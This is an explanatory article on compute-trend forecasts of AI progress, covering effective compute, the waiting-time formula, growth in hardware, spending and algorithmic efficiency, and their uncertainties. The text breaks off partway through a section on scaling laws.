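# Compute-trend forecasts of AI progress: parameter uncertainty, sensitivity analysis and the limits of search

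## What does a compute-trend forecast of AI progress calculate?

A compute-trend forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability by extrapolating growth in the computation developers use to train AI systems. Forecasters usually pick a broad capability. One common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Another is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation the target would require and how much developers will be able to afford each year, then looks for the first year in which they can afford enough.

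### Units

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a large group of experts wrote for policymakers, estimates that the largest training runs to date probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. FLOP is a total and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed.

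An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A growth factor is the multiple by which something grows in a year, and its base-ten logarithm is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in the training compute of the most compute-intensive models at about 5x a year, or 0.7 OOM a year. At that rate, training compute grows roughly 3,000-fold in five years.

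### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, which a raw count of FLOP does not capture. The factor by which the required FLOP falls is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures this gain for image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 by counting the FLOP needed to train each one to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. The most efficient model available by 2018 needed 25 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, and a 2019 model needed 44 times fewer.

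Hernandez and Brown then cited an earlier OpenAI finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If a laboratory has 300,000 times as many FLOP and each achieves as much as 25 did before, the combined gain is 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. (In orders of magnitude the gains add, so 5.5 + 1.4 = 6.9.) They called the product effective compute and plotted both trends on one graph.

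Hernandez and Brown explain this product, effective compute, by asking the reader to imagine scaling up the methods of 2012, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match a model of 2018. The effective compute of the 2018 model is the number of FLOP this scaling would have taken. Effective compute therefore always has a reference year. A run of 10^22 FLOP with 2018 methods counts as 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2012 terms, and a figure in 2012 terms cannot be used in the same calculation as a figure in 2020 terms.

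The figure of 7.5 million is less reliable than the idea behind it. Hernandez and Brown thought 25x was probably too low for the most advanced systems, since efficiency in machine translation had improved about 60-fold in three years. The 300,000x may be too high, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later judged OpenAI's analysis of compute growth too aggressive. Hernandez and Brown measured past progress but declined to say whether either trend would continue, so it was someone else who turned their measure into a forecast.

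### Supply, requirement and waiting time

To get a date, a forecaster needs a supply and a requirement. The supply is the effective compute that developers can use for their largest training run, and it grows every year. The requirement is the effective compute needed to train a system with the target capability. It stays constant as long as the forecaster states it in terms of one reference year's algorithms and counts all later algorithmic progress as growth in the supply.

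In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI estimated that the year's largest training run cost $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the run. For later years, the model increases spending and FLOP per dollar, then multiplies their product by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the starting year. In the model, transformative AI arrives once this supply exceeds the requirement.

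If the supply grows at a steady rate, the rest is short. Call today's supply C and the requirement R. The gap between them, in orders of magnitude, is D = log10(R/C). If supply grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then after T years it has grown by g × T, and it meets the requirement when g × T = D. The waiting time is therefore

T = D/g

or, as Scott Alexander puts it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), "a matter of simple division".

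If the requirement is a million times today's supply, the gap is 6 orders of magnitude. At 10x a year, g is 1 and the wait is 6 years. At 3.6x a year, g is 0.556 and the wait is about 10.8 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, gives 10x a year as a conservative estimate for effective compute. The 3.6x is the growth in physical compute alone in the Epoch AI figures that Alexander uses. Leaving out algorithmic progress would therefore add roughly five years to the forecast.

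The same gap at some other rates:

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year (g) | Years to close a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 19.9 |
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 10.8 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 8.6 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 30x | 1.48 | 4.1 |

An error in the growth rate changes the forecast most when growth is slow. Raising the rate from 2x to 3.6x a year shortens the wait by nine years, while raising it from 10x to 30x shortens it by only two. Each order of magnitude of error in the gap shifts the wait by 1/g years, regardless of the gap's size. That is one year at 10x growth and 1.8 years at 3.6x.

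Most published forecasts give a probability for each year instead of a single date. Epoch AI ran its model many times, drawing the inputs from probability distributions. Its probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which the supply of compute had passed the requirement by then. With the default settings, that probability was 57% for 2030 and 91% for 2100.

### From brain speed to training compute

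People made forecasts of this kind long before anyone spoke of effective compute. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on how many operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec expected AGI in 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted it for the late 2020s.

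Those forecasts compared speeds. But a fast enough computer also needs a program, and in modern AI the program comes from training, which uses most of the computation that goes into making a new system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore considered the computation needed to train a brain rather than run one. She asked in which year an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model. Her main source on algorithmic efficiency was Hernandez and Brown. She calculated a median year of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

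Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates when it will become affordable to train a transformative AI model in one very large run. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive, because somebody may find a cheaper way to build it than this brute-force method. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, therefore suggests treating the estimate as a soft upper bound on the arrival date.

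### Why the requirement is harder to know

Analysts can forecast the supply of compute using chip prices, company budgets and a line fitted to the estimated sizes of past training runs. They have no similar record for the compute that transformative AI would require, because nobody has yet trained such a system and counted the FLOP. The main direct evidence so far is negative. For instance, when Epoch AI built its model, runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI, so Epoch shifted probability away from requirements that low. Genewein and colleagues draw the same contrast, calling compute growth "more tractable" to forecast and the question of what capabilities it will lead to "hard to answer".

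Forecasters have set the requirement in several ways. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that performs about as much computation as the human brain. Epoch AI used a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of its training data. It extrapolated this curve to the point where a human judge could no longer readily tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, which measure the length of task (in skilled human working time) that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. It extrapolates them to a level at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and infers the effective compute needed to reach that level.

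For models built like today's neural networks, Cotra's median estimates of the compute required ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how much experience a model needs before one can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Those medians are 8 to 15 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP. Closing that gap would take 8 to 15 years if compute grew 10x a year, and 14 to 27 years if it grew 3.6x a year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that the distribution combining all her comparisons spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she spent most of her time on it and relatively little on the supply trends. That was reasonable, since the compute requirement seemed to be the larger unknown, but the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, complained that she had spent her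 time on the wrong things.

### Who uses these forecasts

In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe an audience for AGI forecasts of government officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders planning research. They also find that compute-based models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. Some users need only the projection of how much compute will be available. The *International AI Safety Report* projects the growth of training compute to 2030 without naming a date for AGI. Genewein and colleagues extend compute growth of 10x a year over a decade, a ten-billion-fold increase, to ask what that much computation would make possible.

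Some proposals for governing AI would restrict or monitor training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to keep lowering this threshold, because as algorithms become more efficient, a model with the same dangerous capability takes fewer FLOP to train. The paper cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3x to 60x a year. Regulators would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every two years at 3x, or about every seven months at 60x. If this continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, training one would no longer require a large computing cluster that regulators could monitor.

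Forecasters also build these models to commit themselves to specific assumptions. The AI Futures Project does not fully trust its own model, and concedes that only some of the inputs are based on data while the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that writing a guess into a model at least lets other people see and change it.

### Three kinds of doubt

One can accept the formula T = D/g but doubt the numbers put into it. Genewein and colleagues warn that each growth factor is uncertain and that multiplying the factors compounds the uncertainty, so the true rate could be well above or below 10x. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates behind the requirement can move the forecast date by decades. More and better measurement would help reduce these doubts.

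Dividing D by g to get the wait assumes that g stays constant, and there are good reasons to think it won't. Spending on training runs cannot outgrow the world economy forever, which would slow growth, though AI systems that do AI research might speed it up. If g changes, the wait ends when the yearly gains add up to D. For example, if the gap is again 6 orders of magnitude, and supply grows 10x a year for three years and 3.6x a year after that, the last three orders of magnitude take 5.4 years. The total wait is then 8.4 years instead of 6. A forecast based on today's growth rate would be more than two years too early, even if that rate was measured correctly.

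The remaining doubt is about research, which has no symbol in the formula. If 3x of the yearly growth comes from algorithmic efficiency, then six years of it amount to a gain of about 730-fold, from methods that researchers mostly still have to find. The compute requirement also depends on research, because compute produces a capable system only if somebody knows what to train and how. Sarma and colleagues observe that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is assumed and that nobody has demonstrated it. Past efficiency gains do not resolve the doubt, since Hernandez and Brown measured them on tasks that neural networks could already do. For the work that first makes a capability possible, they consider a comparison with brute-force search through the possibilities. This gives an astronomical efficiency gain, but they doubt that such a number means much.

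## How are hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency combined into one growth rate?

A forecaster calculates the supply of effective compute by multiplying three quantities:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic multiplier

The dollars are the cost of one training run. Multiplying that cost by FLOP per dollar, which is hardware price-performance, gives the run's physical compute. The algorithmic multiplier is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference year, so it equals 1 in that year.

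The growth factors multiply as well. If spending grows s-fold in a year, price-performance p-fold and algorithmic efficiency a-fold, then effective compute grows by a factor of s × p × a. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

g = log10(s) + log10(p) + log10(a)

This g is the growth rate in the waiting-time formula T = D/g. Percentage growth rates cannot be added in this way. Growth of 50%, 150% and 200% sums to 400%, or a factor of 5, but the combined growth is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or a factor of 11.25.

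### The calculation behind 10x a year

Genewein and colleagues use annual growth rates of 1.5x for hardware, based on six decades of improvement in computing per dollar; 2.5x for spending, based on the past decade's investment in computing hardware; and 3x for algorithms, based on studies of image classifiers and language models.

| Driver | Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Share of the total |
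|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.5x | 0.18 | 17% |
| Spending | 2.5x | 0.40 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 0.48 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25x | 1.05 | 100% |

The forecast's growth rate of 10x a year is 11.25x rounded down. It compounds to 10^10 over a decade, whereas the unrounded rate would give 3.2 × 10^10, about three times as much.

Genewein and colleagues think the hardware factor is perhaps the least uncertain of the three, but small errors in all of them compound quickly. If each estimate is 20% too high, the true rate is 6.5x a year instead of 11.25x, and the forecast overstates ten years of growth about 240-fold. That is a bad case because all three errors are in the same direction, but 20% is a small error for quantities like these.

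They also estimate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least 4x a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Researchers disagree most about the algorithmic factor, which the next section covers. It is also easy to enter the wrong numbers for hardware and spending into the equation, even though invoices make them look simpler to measure.

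### Whose dollars, and for how long?

The equation works as long as all its terms describe the same training run. Genewein and colleagues base their 2.5x on investment in computing hardware in general. Multiplied by 1.5x for better hardware, it gives 3.75x a year, close to the 4x they report for the largest training runs of the past decade. But the world's supply of chips and the compute used in the largest run can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5x a year and the training compute of frontier language models 5x. If both trends continued for three years, the supply of new computing power would grow about 16-fold and the training compute of frontier models 125-fold.

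It helps to write a run's physical compute in terms of chips instead of dollars:

physical compute = peak speed of the world's AI chips × share used for the run × fraction of peak speed achieved × running time

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers give them a larger share of the chips or let them run longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also found that training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x).

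Neither trend can last. A share cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. It expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If running time stopped growing and developers did not compensate with more chips, growth of 5x a year would fall to 3.6x.

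Running time is also easy to count twice. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training grows 3.5x a year and price-performance grows 1.49x. Multiplied together, they give 5.2x, close to the measured 5x growth in training compute. The cost of a run already reflects its length, since a developer pays for every hour on every chip, so a forecaster who multiplied by another 1.4x for longer runs would overestimate growth at 7.3x. If spending is instead measured by the purchase price of the chips, the forecaster does have to include growth in running time separately.

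Numerical precision causes a similar problem. A chip performs more operations per second when each number takes up 8 bits instead of 16, so switching to 8-bit training raises FLOP per dollar. But researchers had to learn how to train well at low precision, so a forecaster might credit the same gain to algorithms. Epoch AI corrects for precision in its price-performance data by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits.

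Then there is the difference between what a chip can do and what it does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula for the cost of a run that one can rearrange as

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, it delivers about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15% to 35% in most training and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same chip could deliver from 1.8 × 10^17 to 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. A shift toward reinforcement learning therefore reduces FLOP per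 dollar even on the same chips.

### GPT-5 and the compute outside the final run

A developer's computing budget can grow while its largest training run shrinks. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full GPT generation. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

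Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, as for post-training, the further training that follows. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and extra post-training became much more useful. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that competition left it too little time for the necessary experiments and data collection.

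Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the compute used in its flagship model's final training run fell in 2025. Final runs took up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. OpenAI could roughly triple the compute for its final runs without buying more chips by raising their share from 10% to 30%, but it would have less compute left for finding better methods.

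GPT-5 also shows how a forecaster can count an algorithmic gain twice. The tenfold saving on pre-training belongs in the algorithmic multiplier, but OpenAI used at least part of it to make the run smaller. A forecast that multiplied the saving by a 5x rise in physical compute for the same year would count compute that OpenAI did not use.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant 56 times. The 5x trend was based on the largest training runs of their time, some of which did not produce the best models. Epoch AI adds that training compute is itself hard to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, perhaps the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

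The final run also leaves out inference, the computation needed to run a finished model. Developers can improve a reasoning model's answers by giving it more inference compute, and a company's inference capacity determines how many AI agents it can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity (November 2026). Forecasts of how much work AI systems will do therefore need a separate growth rate for inference. Inference and training also compete for the same chips, so strong demand for finished models can hold back the next training run.

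### How fast are hardware and spending growing?

Epoch AI has a good recent measurement for hardware, based on the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 35% (25% to 47%). The new figure is almost the same as the 1.5x that Genewein and colleagues use, but growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only a year and a half of data could therefore have estimated either rate, depending on the period the data covered.

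The series has other weaknesses. It uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and it counts chips at the point of sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on. It prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

The growth rate of spending is harder to determine because it depends on whose spending one counts. The figures below all come from Epoch AI's dashboard, its *Data Insights*, its chip sales data and *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*.

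| Spending on | Growth factor per year | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, by Anthropic | 4x | November 2026 |
| Training of frontier models | 3.5x | November 2026 |
| Compute, by OpenAI | 3x | November 2026 |
| AI chips, by all buyers | 3.1x, then 1.6x | 2023 to 2024, then 2024 to 2025 |
| Capital goods, by five large technology companies | 1.7x | GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2025 |

The rates range from 1.6x to 4x, a range much wider than the error range for hardware. They need not conflict, because Anthropic and OpenAI started from a small base and have been taking a growing share of the world's computing power. They rent most of theirs from the large technology companies.

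### Testing the 2.5x against 2026

The 2.5x that Genewein and colleagues use for spending falls in the middle of that range. One test is to compare it with growth in capital spending, the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what four companies expected in October to spend in 2026. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. The technology news site Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 total at about $410 billion, which implies growth of about 1.8x. Growth over two years is similar. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level, or about 1.7x a year.

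If spending grows 1.8x a year instead of 2.5x, effective compute grows 8.1x a year instead of 11.25x, and closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 6.6 years instead of 5.7. If spending grows 3.5x a year, as the cost of frontier training has, closing the gap takes 5.0 years. The choice of spending measure therefore changes this forecast by about a year and a half.

The test is rough because capital spending is only a proxy for compute. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for about 65% of that total in the third quarter of 2026. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of that quarter's investment in technical infrastructure, and data centers made up the rest. A data center can last up to 40 years and house several generations of chips, so some of this year's spending will only add compute later. Companies also differ on whether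 they count equipment on long leases as capital spending, so Epoch AI had to go back to their financial filings to get comparable figures.

Even money spent directly on chips takes time to become usable compute. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were working by then if chips take three months to go into operation, but only 12 million if they take six.

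Chip rental prices can also move differently from purchase prices. By May 2026, rental prices per chip-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Developers that rent may therefore get fewer FLOP per dollar even while new chips give buyers more.

### Caps on spending and chips

Spending cannot grow at any of these rates for very long. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. At 2.5x a year it would match the whole of today's world product in about five years. Forecasters therefore often put a ceiling on spending, set at some fraction of economic output:

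spending = the smaller of (trend spending, maximum fraction × economic output)

Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, and physical compute then grows only slightly faster than price-performance.

Chip production also limits the size of training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had one of the largest training runs with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from there would reach the low end of that range in late 2028 and the high end in early 2031. Uncertainty about chip supply therefore leaves a range of more than two years for when growth must slow.

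### Will growth slow around 2028 to 2030?

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates what happens when developers can no longer raise their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A data center in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. On these figures, the speed of frontier training systems grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, while their cost grew 2.35x a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubts that anyone will pay this unless AI has become much more capable by then. If spending levels off, growth falls to the 1.4x a year that better price-performance provides. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would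 take another 22 years.

A commenter on the essay thought growth would fall only to about 1.56x a year, because chip production would keep expanding after spending on individual systems stopped rising. They also expected chip sellers' large profit margins to shrink once demand grew more slowly. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would save less than three of the 22 years.

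Construction time could slow compute growth even while investors remain willing to pay. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers must wait for more compute at different scales. They can rent chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A developer investing around $300 billion needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Because investors prefer to expand in steps and see the returns before paying for the next one, longer waits mean fewer steps per decade. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the wait. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth would give a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to around 2035.

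Developers can delay the effect by using a larger share of existing chips. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI compute, as in one Epoch AI illustration, and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80% of the total, and could then grow only about as fast as it does. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide capital spending to more than double every year, starting from about 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

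The companies' accounts already show some strain. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies can borrow, and Amazon's chief executive has told investors it can fund its plans, but further growth increasingly depends on outside money.

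There is also evidence against an early slowdown. All the companies' hints about 2027 that Fitzgerald quotes point to higher spending, and he thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, though that would be only about 1.4x the 2026 total. At Anthropic, revenue has grown even faster than compute, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which makes it easier to pay for larger systems. Construction has sped up as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 it expected the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data center.

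Growth in new computing capacity fell from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

There is a strong case that spending growth must slow, since it needs little more than arithmetic, but the argument for any particular year is much weaker because it depends on how much investors will pay and how quickly AI earns the money back. Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, with the factors of Genewein and colleagues giving 4.5x a year (1.5x from hardware multiplied by 3x from algorithms). That assumes algorithms keep improving at 3x, but Epoch AI expects that slower growth in compute would leave researchers with fewer experiments and make new algorithmic improvements harder to find.

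## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and why do the estimates disagree?

Genewein and colleagues use 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, one of many published estimates whose central values range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Over three years, the lowest rate would cut the compute needed for a given performance about fourfold, and the highest about 200,000-fold. Some of this spread comes from measurement error, and some arises because researchers use the same name for several different quantities.

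### Three ways to measure it

The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the FLOP used. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers and found a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years, or 1.7x a year. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a single technique, but they are usually small because training many models at today's largest scale would cost too much.

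A second method is to fit an equation to models that other people have already trained. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and E the error that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants. They then added time by letting each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. In year Y, a model's effective size is N × e^(u(Y − Y0)) and its effective data is D × e^(v(Y − Y0)), where Y0 is the reference year. The fitted values of u and v show how fast better methods have been substituting for size and data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95%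 confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x.

The third method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the smallest training compute among them falls over time. It needs no equation and works with the newest models, but a few models can determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Ho, points out that treating this pair as a trend implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

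### From 3x to 10x

The interval around the 2024 estimate was originally about 2x to 6x a year, the same range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes. With updated data, it widened to between 1.5x and 64x. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but those with the most compute may also have the best methods. More data of the same kind would not fix this flaw. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

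Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate methods from compute in another way. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, become too easy within a year or two, so none of them shows a long trend. They therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

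capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. The estimate used the three such families with enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The FLOP needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

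The result depends heavily on k. The estimate is 4x a year using Llama 2 alone and 20x using Llama 3.1 alone, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. With statistical error, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. The central estimate rises to 9x if one follows the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models.

In the 2026 essay, Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is higher than the 2024 figure of 3x partly because the earlier figure covered only pre-training, while the new one also covers post-training, where reasoning models had made large gains. Ho adds that the number might change "depending on the day". A simpler comparison between two models implies a lower figure of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

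### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates come from Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher set thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each threshold, fitted a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate across thresholds is 16x a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most is 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x.

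The separate lines range from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and a commenter on the essay argued that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. Reasoning models complicate the estimates further because they reach high scores partly by using more compute when they answer. Scher does not rely on the method alone, and settles on 20x with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Despite the disagreement over method, their forecasts for one recent model were fairly close. Scher expected the compute needed to match it to fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

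Catching up is easier than leading for at least two reasons. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a smaller model on the leading model's output. The first developer to reach a capability has neither advantage. The upper figure of 60x in *The Closing Window* therefore suits its subject, since regulators want to know how soon a small cluster could reproduce a dangerous model. A forecast of when developers will first reach a capability needs the rate of improvement at the frontier, which is harder to observe because it depends on how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

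### Where did the 22,000-fold gain come from?

The 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which innovations produced this gain.

They began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher replaces one part of a modern system with an older version and measures how much efficiency is lost. Their test model was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. No single change was worth as much as a factor of two:

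| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer formula for the activation of each artificial neuron (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17x |
| Newer way to encode the position of each word (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44x |
| Moving the step that keeps values in a stable range (normalization) | 1.87x |
| Newer procedure for adjusting the parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.87x |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05x |

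The gains from separate changes also do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes at once, the loss was 1.33x, whereas multiplying the individual losses predicts 3.43x. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Ablating one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which developers used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. All the innovations they tested, including the change from LSTMs to Transformers, together gave a gain of about 7.9x at this small scale. They took three more gains from other people's research: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying all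 these gains gives about 76x, and the reported 22,000x is about 290 times larger.

Most of the gap disappears if the gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 29 million parameters and fitted the error above the unavoidable minimum to a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

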